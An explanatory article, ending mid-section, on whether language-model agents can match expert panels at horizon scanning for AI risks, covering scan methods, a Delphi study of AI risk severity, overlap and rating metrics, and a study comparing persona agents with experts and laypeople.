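# Language-model agents for horizon scanning of AI risks compared with expert foresight

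## Horizon scanning, expert foresight and language-model agents

Horizon scanning is the organised search for early signs of threats and opportunities that few people have recognised yet. It is a branch of foresight, which is structured thinking about possible futures. Unlike forecasting, foresight need not give probabilities. A scan usually produces a short list of emerging issues, with a paragraph or a page on each. Expert panels have traditionally drawn up these lists over several months. A large language model can draft one in minutes, and researchers have begun to test whether models can match experts, including on risks created by AI. Any such test depends on what the experts do and how trustworthy their lists are.

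### What a scan is for

*A horizon scan of global conservation issues for 2014* defines horizon scanning as a search beyond the near term for possible threats and opportunities that most people in a field have not yet noticed. Scanners look for weak signals, which are early, ambiguous signs such as a first laboratory result, and for wild cards, which are unlikely events with large effects. *Reporting Horizon Scanning Studies* lists both as inputs to a scan, along with trends and drivers of change.

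Conservation scientists have run a global horizon scan every year since 2009, prompted by the field's failure to anticipate the environmental costs of biofuels. In 2006 President George Bush announced a programme to introduce biofuels, and the European Union followed with similar policies. Conservationists had not discussed the costs, which became apparent only much later. According to the Applied Ecologists Blog's *Conservation issues on the horizon* (2019), William Sutherland, the Cambridge scientist who leads the scans, was struck by how unprepared the field had been for a problem it could perhaps have foreseen if anyone had been looking.

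Horizon scanning identifies events that might be worth forecasting. Forecasting comes later and estimates the probability of a defined event, whose outcome will eventually be known. For example, in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a survey from May and June of that year, the median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, gave 70%, and the general public 35%.

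Risk assessment also starts from known hazards, and estimates how likely and how bad each one is. In practice, researchers use these labels loosely. *Trouble on the horizon*, a review of futures methods for biological invasions, criticises many studies in that field for calling near-term monitoring "horizon scanning", and it does not count surveys of priority issues as scans. By that strict standard, the best-known recent expert exercise on AI risks, described below, is not a horizon scan, because its experts rated an existing list.

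### How an expert panel does it

*A horizon scan of biological conservation issues for 2026*, by Sutherland, Butchart and colleagues, shows the procedure in its most developed form. Each of the 26 scientists, practitioners and policymakers on the panel submitted two to five issues, drawn from their own research or from consulting others, and together they consulted an estimated 700 people. Of the 96 issues submitted, the organisers set aside six about shifts in geopolitical funding because these were already happening. They then merged duplicates, which left 88 issues for scoring.

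Every panellist then scored every issue alone and in confidence, from 1 to 1,000, for its novelty and its potential impact on biodiversity over the next five to ten years. The organisers handed out the list in three different orders so that tired scorers would not all neglect the same items. They then converted the scores to ranks. Among the top-ranked issues, they merged one more pair and replaced two others, one because it raised ethical concerns and one because it had appeared in a previous scan. They also removed three issues that more than 55% of the panel had already heard of. Panellists could argue for an exception, and one issue was reinstated, which left 35 issues.

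Before the workshop, in September 2025, each panellist researched four or five issues that someone else had submitted. The panel discussed all 35 issues, scoring each again immediately after discussing it. The published list contains the 15 issues with the highest median ranks. They include the plastic cable that fibre-optic drones leave on battlefields in Ukraine, and the effect that appetite-suppressing drugs may have on farmland if people eat less beef.

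Most of this work consists of discarding issues. About one issue in six survived, and even a plausible, important and correct issue could be rejected because it was already well known. Other panels narrow their lists in the same way, with their own refinements. In *A 2026 horizon scan for biodiversity conservation in South Africa*, Seymour, Tolley and colleagues (2026) reduced 51 issues from 14 professionals to ten. They assigned two anonymous "cynics" to criticise each shortlisted issue and did not let its proposer speak first.

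While preparing the 2026 workshop, the organisers of the global scan realised that somebody had used generative AI to prepare two of the submissions. The panel gave both extra scrutiny, and neither reached the final 15. This is weak evidence against machine-written issues. If both were among the 35, as the scrutiny at the workshop implies, two issues drawn at random would both have missed the final list about one time in three.

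### The Delphi study of AI risks

The cycle of private scoring, feedback and rescoring comes from the Delphi study, in which experts answer a survey anonymously over several rounds and receive feedback on the group's answers between rounds. Anonymity keeps people from accepting an argument just because someone senior made it. Repeated rounds let people change their minds after reading others' reasons or discovering that they had misread the question, so the disagreement left at the end is more likely to be real. The conservation scans modify the method by bringing the panel together to talk.

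Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, applied this method to AI risks. They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, 214 of whom completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. The 24 risk categories came from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which uses them to sort 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks. Experts rated severity only for categories they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people judged each one.

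For each risk an expert spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to 2030. Catastrophic meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on a comparable scale, such as global democratic collapse. The experts did this once for a business-as-usual scenario, in which governments and organisations add no new AI-specific safeguards, and once for a scenario of "pragmatic mitigations", in which they make cost-effective efforts. In the second and third rounds they saw how everybody else had answered and why, and could revise. These five risks came out as the most severe under business as usual:

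| Risk | Mean severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophic harm by 2030, business as usual (95% interval) | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics (AI "races") | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
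| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% |

The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm under business as usual. With mitigations, five stayed above 10% (the three marked in the table, environmental harm, and inequality with unemployment), and none fell below 5%.

The order of the risks in the table means very little, because three tie for first place and the fifth is only 0.05 points behind. Sorting by the chance of catastrophe instead of mean severity would move competitive dynamics from joint first to fourth. A model that ranked false information first and weapons fifth would do badly on a rank comparison, even though its severity scores could be almost the same as the experts'.

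Saeri and colleagues also asked all the experts, whatever their specialism, to name the three risks that worried them most. The answers varied widely. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, named by 26.8% of experts, followed by power centralisation (23.5%), disinformation and influence (22.1%), then loss of consensus reality and dangerous capabilities (21.6% each). If the experts had picked at random, each risk would have drawn 12.5%, roughly half the share of the top choice. The rankings also depended a good deal on the question. Overreliance on AI and its unsafe use, for example, ranked eighth as a concern but twentieth by severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that people may worry more about salient risks outside their own field, or may care about things that the severity scale does not capture.

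### Why an expert list is a benchmark and not the truth

Expert lists are the obvious baseline for studies of language models, but their contents depend on who is on the panel. Saeri and colleagues point out that they recruited risk specialists rather than forecasters with a track record, that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their peers, and that 79% of the sample came from Europe or North America. Domain experts also tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than superforecasters do.

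Comparing the Forecasting Research Institute survey with the Delphi panel suggests how large such differences can be. The survey's experts saw at most a 25% chance, by 2031, of any AI-driven event that kills 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The Delphi panel gave a 21% chance that weapons and cyberattacks alone would cause a level of harm that, measured in deaths, starts at one million. The scales differ because the Delphi scale also counts damage to rights and institutions, but it would be hard to call the panels interchangeable.

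Panels that follow the same protocol diverge too. Kemp, Adam and colleagues (2020), in *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020*, repeated a 2017 scan with 38 participants instead of 27 and got a substantially different list. They attributed this to a more diverse panel, better methods, a broader definition of the field and three years of new research, but the design cannot separate these causes. They also declined to rank their 20 final issues, to avoid suggesting a precision that the scores lacked. The 2017 scan, *A transatlantic perspective on 20 emerging issues in biological engineering*, cautions that a broad issue such as "regulation of bioengineering" includes many narrower ones and so tends to score higher than any of them. An expert ranking may therefore partly reflect the wording of the items.

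The best evidence on how often the experts turn out to be right is *Ten Years On*, a review of the 15 topics in the first conservation scan of 2009. Five had gone on to have widespread effects, including microplastic pollution, synthetic meat and mobile sensing. Six had moderate effects, one had little effect, and three had not emerged. Kemp and colleagues credit the conservation scans with finding microplastics and cultivated meat about six years before the public noticed them.

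That record is respectable, but the scanners reviewed their own work and could have applied the label "moderate" generously. The review also covered only the 15 topics the panel chose, leaving out important developments of the decade that the panel never listed. It therefore gives a rough idea of the panel's precision (the share of its listed topics that mattered) but no idea of its recall (the share of important developments that it listed).

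Defenders of scanning reply that accuracy is the wrong test. Kemp and colleagues describe the aim as building "societal preparedness", and Mongabay, an environmental news site, similarly concluded from the 2026 conservation scan that the exercise should improve preparedness more than accuracy. The conservation panel's 2016 warning about unregulated fishing in the central Arctic Ocean gives this argument some support. An international agreement that took effect in 2021 has ruled out such fishing for at least 16 years. If only warnings that came true counted, this one would be a miss, though it may have been a success. Sutherland and colleagues accept that nobody can tell whether listing an issue changed what happened to it.

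Still, judging scans by preparedness alone favours long lists, because any extra item might be the one that matters, and a list of everything doesn't help anyone prepare. The human scans avoid this by limiting the list to 15 items and having experts debate which to include. A fair test of a language model must be just as selective, and it must also allow for the possibility that the experts may have missed an item that the model lists.

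### What agents could take over

Language models can be used in this procedure in three forms. The simplest is a single prompt, where someone asks for emerging AI risks and the model answers from what it learned in training. A persona agent is a model prompted to play a participant with a given role or attitude, such as a sceptical regulator. It has no tools or lasting memory, and several of them can form a panel. A tool-using agent searches, reads and writes over many steps to complete a task, so it can find a paper from last week and check a claim against it.

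Only the tool-using agent is suited to the search itself. A single prompt or a persona relies on training data, which is a poor source for issues that hardly anyone has written about. Automated scanning is older than language models, and Seymour and colleagues note that it covers a lot of ground systematically but needs well-chosen keywords and returns large amounts of material that people must filter. Experts can reach information that is not yet online and spot issues that have no keyword yet. An agent that rewrites its own queries as it reads should ease the keyword problem, but it cannot retrieve knowledge that nobody has written down, which the conservation panel sought by canvassing 700 people.

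All three forms can generate candidate issues. Personas can add variety by answering from different positions, and any model can work through an exercise such as the Futures Wheel, which involves repeatedly asking what would happen next. Grouping the issues is simpler, and a single prompt can do it if given the list. The organisers of the 2026 scan had to spot only a few overlapping submissions among 96, but merging becomes a large part of the job with a thousand machine-written items.

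Ranking is harder to delegate to a model. A model can score an issue out of 1,000, and a group of personas can go through several rounds as a simulated Delphi panel, but a model can only guess whether a particular community has heard of an issue. The conservation scan measured novelty partly by asking its panellists this question. Any of the three can try to write up the chosen issues, but a tool-using agent can also attach sources it has opened.

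Model-written lists of AI harms began as design aids for developers. Buçinca, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *AHA!*, paired the people a system might affect with each way it might go wrong, wrote a short vignette for each pair, and had GPT-3 and 98 crowd workers complete it with a harm. Five scenarios, from hiring to disease diagnosis, yielded 4,113 harms. The model and the crowd produced similar numbers of unique harms but of different types, so together they covered more than either did alone. Nine responsible-AI professionals reviewed the output and found harms they believed they would have missed, but they also noted that the tool replaced the problem of thinking of harms with the demanding job of reviewing them. *ECHO* (2025) builds on the same kind of grid, and *RiskLens* (2026) places AHA! in a family of tools, some of which now retrieve reports of real incidents. Herdel, Šćepanović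 and colleagues (2024), in *ExploreGen*, had GPT-4 list uses of AI rather than harms. In the role of a senior specialist, it listed 138 uses of facial recognition across 46 domains and marked eight as unlikely. In the role of an experienced judge, it sorted them by the risk classes of the EU's AI Act. Compliance experts agreed with 94.5% of the risk labels, though they saw the model's answer before giving their own. The list also covered 72 of the 75 uses (96%) that Herdel and colleagues had collected from 97 papers, under a relaxed rule that counted "detect fatigue in individuals" as a match for a use about drowsy drivers.

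## How overlap and quality are measured

An agent's score against an expert list depends on what counts as the same risk. Herdel and colleagues reported 96% recall, but a stricter matching rule would probably have given a lower figure for the same two lists. Researchers match risks using human coders, a numerical similarity score or another language model as judge.

### Deciding what counts as a match

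Human coders read both lists and mark the pairs that describe the same risk. With 20 expert risks and 60 agent risks there are 1,200 possible pairs, and almost none of them match, so the percentage of pairs on which coders agree overstates their reliability. Two coders who each marked 14 pairs at random would still agree on about 98% of the 1,200, but they would score about zero on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) gives the formula as κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ), where Pₒ is the observed agreement and Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance.

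Embedding similarity is much faster. An embedding model turns each risk statement into a list of numbers, and the cosine similarity of two such lists is close to 1 when the statements are close in meaning. The researcher picks a threshold above which two statements count as one. In *Agent-Supported Foresight for AI Systemic Risks* (Fröhling, Giaconia and colleagues, 2026), persona agents worked through a Futures Wheel, and a language model decided which of the resulting statements to merge. It merged "Social communication abilities weaken across populations" with "Interpersonal communication abilities weaken at scale", a pair with a similarity of 0.75. It kept "Widespread mental health decline burdens healthcare systems" separate from "Trust in mental health systems collapses nationally", at 0.68. A threshold of 0.70 would have reproduced both decisions. But the first pair is two wordings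 of one risk and the second is two different problems on the same topic, and their similarities differ by only 0.07. Another embedding model might need a different threshold.

A language model can judge answers by meaning, but its accuracy depends on how much it has to compare at once. *ListQA* (Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran, 2026) tested models on questions whose answer is a list of facts. A program first pairs each item in the model's answer with at most one item in the reference list, choosing the pairs that share the most words overall. A second model then marks each pair as correct or incorrect, and leftover items count as wrong. The resulting scores correlated at 0.965 with human grading of 3,313 list items. The judge did badly when shown the whole list at once, because it tended to accept everything when most items looked plausible.

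Those lists contained named items, such as song titles and award winners. Because risks don't have names, two statements of the same risk may share no words, and pairing them by wording could fail before they reach the judge. Evidence from software security is a little closer to this problem. *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026) used a model judge to decide whether a reported flaw matched a known vulnerability. The judge agreed with two human annotators on 48 of 50 findings, and in both disagreements it rejected a match that the humans had accepted.

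Even a strict judge gives some credit for generic content. *PIA-Bench* (Zheng, Mai and colleagues, 2026) compared model-written privacy risks with those that US federal agencies had documented for 73 computer systems. Its judge, GPT-5.5, had instructions to match two items only if they concerned the same problem with the same kind of data, and to reject doubtful cases. As a control, the study also scored each system's model-written list against the documented risks of a different, randomly chosen system. The control reached an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of about 0.18, compared with 0.40 for the best model, GPT-5.4 mini, against the correct systems' risks. Any study of AI risks could run the same control, for instance by scoring a model's list for an AI toy against the experts' list for a hiring tool.

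Partial matches are hard to score with any method. According to *SAFARI* (2026), a benchmark for hazard analysis of vehicles, models often find the main malfunction but leave out the conditions that make it dangerous, such as a bend in the road, a slippery surface or surrounding traffic. A yes-or-no rule must give such an answer full credit or none. *ContractEval* (2025), which tests models on finding risky clauses in contracts, gives no credit unless the answer covers the whole passage that the lawyers marked.

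### Precision, recall and list length

Suppose experts list 20 risks, an agent lists 60, and 14 of the agent's risks each match a different expert risk. The agent must then cut its list to the 20 risks it ranks as most important, and eight of those match.

| Measure | Formula | 60 agent risks, 14 matches | 20 agent risks, 8 matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | matches / expert risks | 0.70 | 0.40 |
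| Precision | matches / agent risks | 0.23 | 0.40 |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| F2 | 5 × precision × recall / (4 × precision + recall) | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Jaccard overlap | matches / (expert risks + agent risks − matches) | 0.21 | 0.25 |

The long list has a recall of 0.70 largely because it is three times as long as the experts' list. At equal length, the agent finds 40% of their risks, or eight of 20. This is better than chance, since dropping 40 items at random would have left four or five matches on average. Comparing lists of equal length therefore also tests whether the agent can pick out its most important ideas, which is most of the work in a human scan.

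The short list scores higher on F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, while the long list scores higher on F2, which gives recall more weight. A regulator worried about missing a risk may prefer F2, while a panel with one afternoon to read the list may prefer F1. Jaccard overlap equals F1 / (2 − F1), so it always ranks results in the same order as F1 and adds no further information.

Real tools show the same trade-off. *RiskRAG* (2025), which retrieves likely risks for AI model documentation, reached a recall of 0.78 with 15 items per model, but precision fell as the list grew. Zheng and colleagues scored their lists after three, five and ten items. GPT-5.4 mini's F1 for privacy risks rose from 0.27 to 0.35 and then 0.40, while the wrong-system control rose from 0.09 to 0.13 and then 0.18. The model's lead over the control therefore did not grow between five and ten items.

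When an agent sorts articles for people to read, the natural measure is how much reading it saves. In *Horizon Scans can be accelerated using novel information retrieval and artificial intelligence* (2025), a system that combined a language model with older machine-learning methods ranked news articles for a health scan. Reviewers who read only the top half of the ranking would have found 96% of the relevant articles. In a scan of quantum technology, they would have found 88%.

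### Granularity and duplicates

The example above assumed that every match was one to one, but this is rarely the case. An expert might write "AI-generated false information" where the agent lists fake election videos, automated propaganda and invented medical advice separately. Suppose 22 of the agent's 60 items match expert risks, but together they cover only the same 14 risks as before. If all 22 count as correct, precision rises from 0.23 to 0.37 and F1 from 0.35 to 0.48. If the researcher merges the eight surplus items into the items they overlap with, the agent's list shrinks to 52, precision is 0.27 and F1 is 0.39. All three F1 scores are defensible, so a study has to state its counting rule.

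Broad items cause the opposite problem. If "criminals misuse AI" earns credit for fraud, cyberattacks and blackmail, one vague item counts as finding three of the experts' risks. An agent that listed only "AI may harm people" could match every item on the experts' list and score perfectly on both precision and recall. Requiring one-to-one matches prevents this, but it also penalises an agent that sensibly groups related risks.

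Matching by category has a similar effect. Each category in the MIT AI Risk Repository holds about 72 risks on average, so an agent that wrote one generic sentence per category would have complete recall by category but could miss nearly all the specific risks. *Artificial Intelligence-Related Risks in Interventional Pulmonology*, which combined lists from five models, acknowledges that its domains grouped together some conceptually distinct items.

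Human scanners try to fix the level of detail before anyone submits an issue. For the 2017 scan *A transatlantic perspective on 20 emerging issues in biological engineering*, the organisers sent participants one topic written at five levels of detail. Level 1, research that could be used for good or harm, was too broad to be useful. Level 5 was a single symposium about a pause on experiments that give viruses new abilities. The organisers asked for issues near Level 3, such as changes in how governments regulate those experiments. Giving the agent and the experts the same example would remove much of the difference in detail before anyone compares their issues.

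Deduplication also needs a rule. Fröhling and colleagues told their model to merge only items with "exactly the same meaning", which in one run reduced 27 risks to 25. Their deduplicated representative list for a companion chatbot still includes three entries that a human editor might well have called one risk: a general deterioration in physical and mental health, a mental health decline that burdens healthcare, and a global rise in mental health emergencies. Matching by wording alone is cruder still, and *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026), which applies a hazard-analysis tool to the tool's own design, lists the danger that such matching will count equivalent findings twice or lose them.

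### Quality ratings and blinding

Overlap does not show whether a risk was worth listing, so researchers also have people rate each item, usually from 1 to 5. The raters judge plausibility (whether the harm could follow from the technology), specificity (whether the risk belongs to this use of AI or to any computer system), novelty (whether the rater has seen the idea before), and usefulness (whether the item would help someone make a decision). Most studies add severity and likelihood, as the rubric of Fröhling and colleagues does, but these ratings describe the risks themselves, so a list of extinction scenarios would get top scores for severity without being a better scan.

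These ratings depend on the rater. A risk that is new to a nurse may be familiar to a specialist in medical AI. Raters may also find novel risks less plausible, because a familiar risk is easier to believe. Some raters are harsher than others, so the 2017 bioengineering scan converted each participant's scores to Z scores by subtracting that person's average and dividing by their standard deviation. A score of 700 becomes 2.0 if the participant's average is 600 and standard deviation is 50, but 0.5 if the average is 650 and the standard deviation is 100.

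The Z-score correction works only if all raters see a comparable mixture of items. If one group rated only the agent's risks and another only the experts', Z scores would give both lists an average of zero and erase any difference in quality between them. Raw scores would keep that difference but combine it with differences between the groups of raters. A list's average rating also depends on its length, since a long list can contain the ten best risks and still have a poor average.

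Raters should not know who wrote an item, because people may score machine-written text higher or lower just because a machine wrote it. Fröhling and colleagues hid the source of each risk, but style can still reveal it. One of their agents' risks concerned surging "regulatory compliance costs" for international companies, while one layperson wrote "A lot of people could die".

People who check a model's decisions also need to judge each case without knowing what the model decided. The annotators in the code-auditing study labelled 50 findings without seeing the model judge's answers. In *LITMUS* (2026), which links uses of AI to known risks, three experts instead saw the system's judgments on 50 records and marked them as correct, incorrect or unclear. Marking existing judgments is quicker, but it can lead people to accept an answer because it looks reasonable.

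### Agreement between raters

Krippendorff's alpha extends the idea behind kappa to any number of raters and allows for missing ratings. The formula is α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ, where Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance-level agreement gives 0. The ordinal version, which suits 1-to-5 ratings, treats 4 versus 5 as a smaller disagreement than 1 versus 5.

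Raters can agree closely and still be wrong. When Fröhling and colleagues had three language models sort 75 consequences into risks, benefits and unclear cases, alpha was 0.91 among the models, compared with 0.73 among three of the human authors. Models trained on much the same text may share the same mistakes. *How does AI perform compared to human expert panels*, a pilot study of medical Delphi panels, found that all the models, including the worst performers, agreed among themselves more than a real panel did. Low agreement among experts isn't always a defect, since they may have good reasons to differ about a risk that nobody has seen yet.

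Researchers can compare a model judge with the experts' pooled answer, such as the median, or treat it as one more rater and measure its agreement with each expert in turn. A pooled answer hides the spread of opinion. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) describes a problem with studying only the items on which experts disagreed. Selecting those items lowers the measured agreement among the experts, so even a human put in the judge's place can seem to outperform the panel. In *Judge's Verdict*, human raters had an average kappa of 0.80 with one another, and a model judge counts as human-like if its own average is within one standard deviation of that.

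### Diversity

A list can match well, earn good ratings and still dwell on one kind of harm. To measure breadth, Fröhling and colleagues sorted risks into six categories (political, economic, social, technological, environmental and legal) and calculated a normalised Shannon diversity index:

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ / ln 6

Here pᵢ is the share of risks in category i, and an empty category adds nothing to the sum. The index is 0 when every risk falls into one category and 1 when all six have equal shares. For a list of 20 risks, 15 social and 5 legal, the shares are 0.75 and 0.25. The sum is 0.75 × 0.288 + 0.25 × 1.386 = 0.562, and dividing by ln 6, which is 1.792, gives 0.31. An equal split between the two categories would give only 0.39, because the other four would still be empty.

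The index would also be 0.31 for 15 environmental risks and 5 political ones, because it doesn't depend on which categories the risks fall into. It also doesn't measure quality, so twenty absurd risks spread evenly across the categories would score close to 1. The score also depends on how the risks are sorted. Fröhling and colleagues used a model to assign each risk to a single category. Their "political" category includes the government's impact on health, while "social" includes health consciousness, so a risk about overloaded mental health services could arguably go in either.

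### Comparing priorities

When two lists rank the same risks, the usual measure is Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

In this formula, d is the difference between a risk's two ranks and n is the number of risks. Identical orders give 1 and reversed orders give −1. When items tie, each gets the average of the ranks they occupy, and the ordinary correlation between the two sets of ranks replaces the shortcut formula. Kendall's W measures how closely all members of a panel agree on one order, on a scale from 0 to 1. The 2017 bioengineering scan used both measures to study how its participants differed.

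Ranks don't show how far apart the scores are, which matters when scores are close, as they are for the top five risks in the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues. If a model put false information first and weapons last but kept the other three in the experts' order, its ranking would have a correlation of −0.45 with theirs. Correlations between short lists are also noisy. With five untied risks, a random order has a 1 in 24 chance of a correlation of 0.9 or more.

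Rank correlation covers only the risks that appear on both lists, which for the agent with 60 items are the 14 matches. The agent could rank those 14 in the same order as the experts did but below all 46 items that the experts never mentioned, and the correlation would still be 1. A comparison of each side's top ten would then show no risks in common.

### Errors, discoveries and accuracy

In the standard calculation, each of the agent's 46 unmatched risks lowers precision, whether it is nonsense or a risk that the experts missed. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) found similar omissions when it compared a model's links between hazards and losses with those in an expert handbook on safety analysis. Several of the model's apparent errors were valid links that the handbook had left out, including one between needless radiation exposure of a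 bystander and physical injury to a bystander.

A fairer method is to have blinded experts judge the unmatched items, add the ones they accept to the original experts' list, and score both sides against the combined list. If they accepted 15 of the 46 as valid and distinct, the combined list would have 35 risks. The agent would have found 29 of them (83%) and the original experts 20 (57%), and the agent's precision would rise from 0.23 to 0.48. These figures would probably overstate the agent's performance, because accepting a plausible risk is easier than thinking of one, and a longer list has more chances of containing items that experts accept.

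Experts also miss points that other experts raise. *Artificial intelligence can match domain experts in evidence extraction and critical appraisal* compared experts' and models' assessments of cancer research papers. The experts often raised different but compatible points about the same paper, and the models overlapped more with the experts' combined answers than with any one expert's. A recall of 0.70 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how a second group of experts would have scored. In *Scalable Delphi* (2026), two human panels gave probability estimates that differed by 16.6 percentage points on average, while GPT-5.1's estimates came within 5.0 points of one panel's.

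Agreement between models and experts doesn't show that the risks are real. Models learn from text that experts wrote, so the two can agree because both repeat what people already say about AI. The pulmonology study describes its own lists as hypotheses about the current discussion rather than evidence of how often harm occurs. Checking accuracy requires outside evidence, such as the share of listed risks that later appear in news or incident records (the hit rate).

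Incident records are an imperfect check too, because they contain little about the new threats that a scan is supposed to find. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) compared an expert ranking of security risks with a large collection of incidents and found only weak agreement (kappa of about 0.20, with an interval that included zero). Recent events or the previous year's list may have swayed the experts. But two threats they ranked highly had almost no public incidents because they were new, and one category had many incidents partly because its definition was broad.

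### What a scan should report

Readers can judge these choices only if the scanners disclose them. *Reporting Horizon Scanning Studies* offers a prototype checklist for health technology scans, with 28 mandatory items and 7 optional ones. Scanners should report their full search strategy, the date of each search, and the name and version of any AI tool they searched with. They should say how many people screened each record, whether those people worked independently, and which steps were automated. The checklist also covers how many records survived each stage, the limitations of the process, and any protocol and later changes to it. A list of rejected items with reasons is optional, but it would be among the most useful things to publish for an agent because it would show what the filtering removed.

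Researchers at the UK's national centre for health horizon scanning, who wrote the checklist, tried an early version on 17 of the centre's own reports. All 17 explained why the scan was needed. Only 46% of those to which the item applied described the selection process, 38% gave the search strategy, 9% listed rejected items and none gave a protocol. The researchers note that confidentiality can prevent a protocol from being published.

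The checklist has no separate item for the prompt or the number of runs, though both can change an agent's list of risks. When Fröhling and colleagues combined repeated runs of the same pipeline, the number of different risks kept growing until about the twentieth run.

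## The controlled comparison of agents, experts and laypeople

The most direct test of agents against people on AI risks comes from Fröhling and colleagues, who presented it in April 2026 at CHI, a conference on human-computer interaction. They gave the same foresight exercise to language-model personas, professionals and members of the public, and had other professionals rate the resulting risks. The raters more often judged the agents' risks to be systemic, meaning that the effects would spread beyond individual users to a society, market or institution. They also rated the agents' risks as slightly more severe but no more novel, and found the risks people identified easier to understand.

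The exercise covered four uses of AI at different technology readiness levels (TRLs), which run from 1 (basic principles observed) to 9 (in full operation). Companion chatbots are at level 9. A soft toy that answers children's science questions is at level 7, since early versions are already in homes. A griefbot, which imitates a dead relative using old messages, is at level 5. A "death app" that matches people who want to end their lives with providers of assisted dying is only a concept, at level 2. An earlier proposal for simulating future technologies advised against going below level 4, and Fröhling and colleagues included the death app to test that limit.

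All four uses offer personal support of some kind. The results therefore provide little evidence about dangerous capabilities, weapons or races between developers, which ranked highest for severity in the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues.

### How the agents produced their risks

Both the agents and the people used the Futures Wheel, which the futurist Jerome Glenn described in 1972. Participants write a trend, idea or event in the middle of a sheet of paper and ask, "If this occurs, then what happens next?" They write the answers in a ring around it, then ask the same question about each answer to form a second ring. Three rings are usually enough. The UN Development Programme's guide, *Introduction to the Futures Wheel*, describes the method as a team exercise. The method requires no technical documents or special expertise, so agents, experts and laypeople can all attempt it.

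In the agents' version, six copies of GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, replaced the team. Each had a different attitude to recent AI developments: alarmed, sceptical, overwhelmed, curious, cautiously optimistic or enthusiastic. The six worked in parallel without seeing one another's answers. Each agent listed immediate consequences of the AI use in the first round and what would follow from those in the second. The third round asked for systemic consequences, which the prompt defined as significant effects on international markets, public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole that can spread at scale. Fröhling and colleagues adapted this definition from the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Every answer also had to name a "significant impact", and the agents had to describe everything as certain and already happening.

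One griefbot risk shows how this works. In the first round, the agents suggested that legal frameworks would evolve to regulate how AI represents the dead. In the second, they suggested that families would go to court over the misuse of avatars. The third round led to the entry in the final list, "Judiciary systems worldwide face overload from AI avatar litigation", with delays in justice and public distrust of legal institutions as the results. The agents then labelled each of their consequences as a risk, a benefit or unclear, and labelled this one a risk. Finally, another model removed duplicates, but kept this entry separate from two related ones, a surge in legal services for digital legacies and costly legal conflicts for technology companies.

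This chain includes no estimate of how many griefbot lawsuits there would be or how many the courts could absorb. If each of the three links had a 50% chance of holding, given that the previous one held, the probability of overloaded courts would be one in eight. The finished statement omits this uncertainty because the prompt required certainties.

The labelling step was fairly reliable. Three of the authors also labelled 75 of the consequences, and by majority they classed 25 as risks. The agents identified all 25 and wrongly added two that the authors had considered unclear.

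Giving the agents a range of attitudes greatly reduced the share of risks in the output. In a pilot without that range, over 90% of the third-round consequences were risks. With it, the average run for the toy produced 86 consequences, of which 32 (37%) were risks, and the average run for the griefbot produced 110, of which 58 (53%) were risks. Removing duplicates left 27 risks for the toy and 47 for the griefbot. The share of risks therefore depends heavily on which attitudes the researchers choose, and is a poor measure of how dangerous a technology is. In a scan that wants only risks, most of what the hopeful agents write would be discarded, so they are useful mainly if they find problems that the gloomy agents overlook.

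Fröhling and colleagues ran the pipeline 30 times for each use, and the mix of topics hardly changed between runs. The number of distinct risks levelled off after about 20 runs, which shows the limit of what one model will produce from one set of prompts. A different model might have produced more. In ten trial runs each, GPT-5 averaged 122 consequences per run, compared with 84 for Llama 3.3 70B and 81 for GPT-4.1 mini. The team still chose GPT-4.1 mini, which was about four times faster than GPT-5 and about 75 times cheaper. In these trials, all three models wrote mostly about social consequences and almost never about the environment.

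### The people who took part

Fröhling and colleagues collected the human risks from 42 domain experts and 42 laypeople in the United States, recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Everyone worked alone in an online version of the Futures Wheel. Twenty-four experts and 24 laypeople worked without AI help, with six from each group on each AI use, matching the six agents in a run. The other 18 in each group worked on the toy, the griefbot or the death app, and could get AI suggestions through a chat window or a button that generated consequences. The team then labelled and deduplicated the participants' answers in the same way as the agents' output.

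Participants counted as experts because of their occupation. Teachers and other education staff considered the toy, psychologists the griefbot, and doctors and nurses the death app. Software engineers, product developers and interface designers considered the chatbot. These experts knew the settings, but the requirement was much weaker than in the conservation scans, where panellists submit issues from their own research and canvass hundreds of colleagues. Two of the six psychologists who worked unaided were under 25.

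Three other groups rated the risks. In the first study, 170 professionals (developers, designers, decision makers, lawyers and healthcare workers) rated the agents' risks. In the second, a separate group of 120 rated the human risks. They scored most qualities from 1 to 5 and answered yes or no on whether a risk was systemic. In the third, seven "domain leaders" gave interviews about the toy, the griefbot and the death app, then rated risks from both sources in a survey. Their fields included child-computer interaction, death studies and bioethics, but "leader" overstates their seniority, since four of the seven were doctoral candidates.

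The professional raters also had to pass a test by agreeing that a sample risk was systemic. This removed careless raters, but it would also have removed anyone with a stricter idea of what systemic means, so it probably raised the systemic scores of every list.

### How many risks each group found

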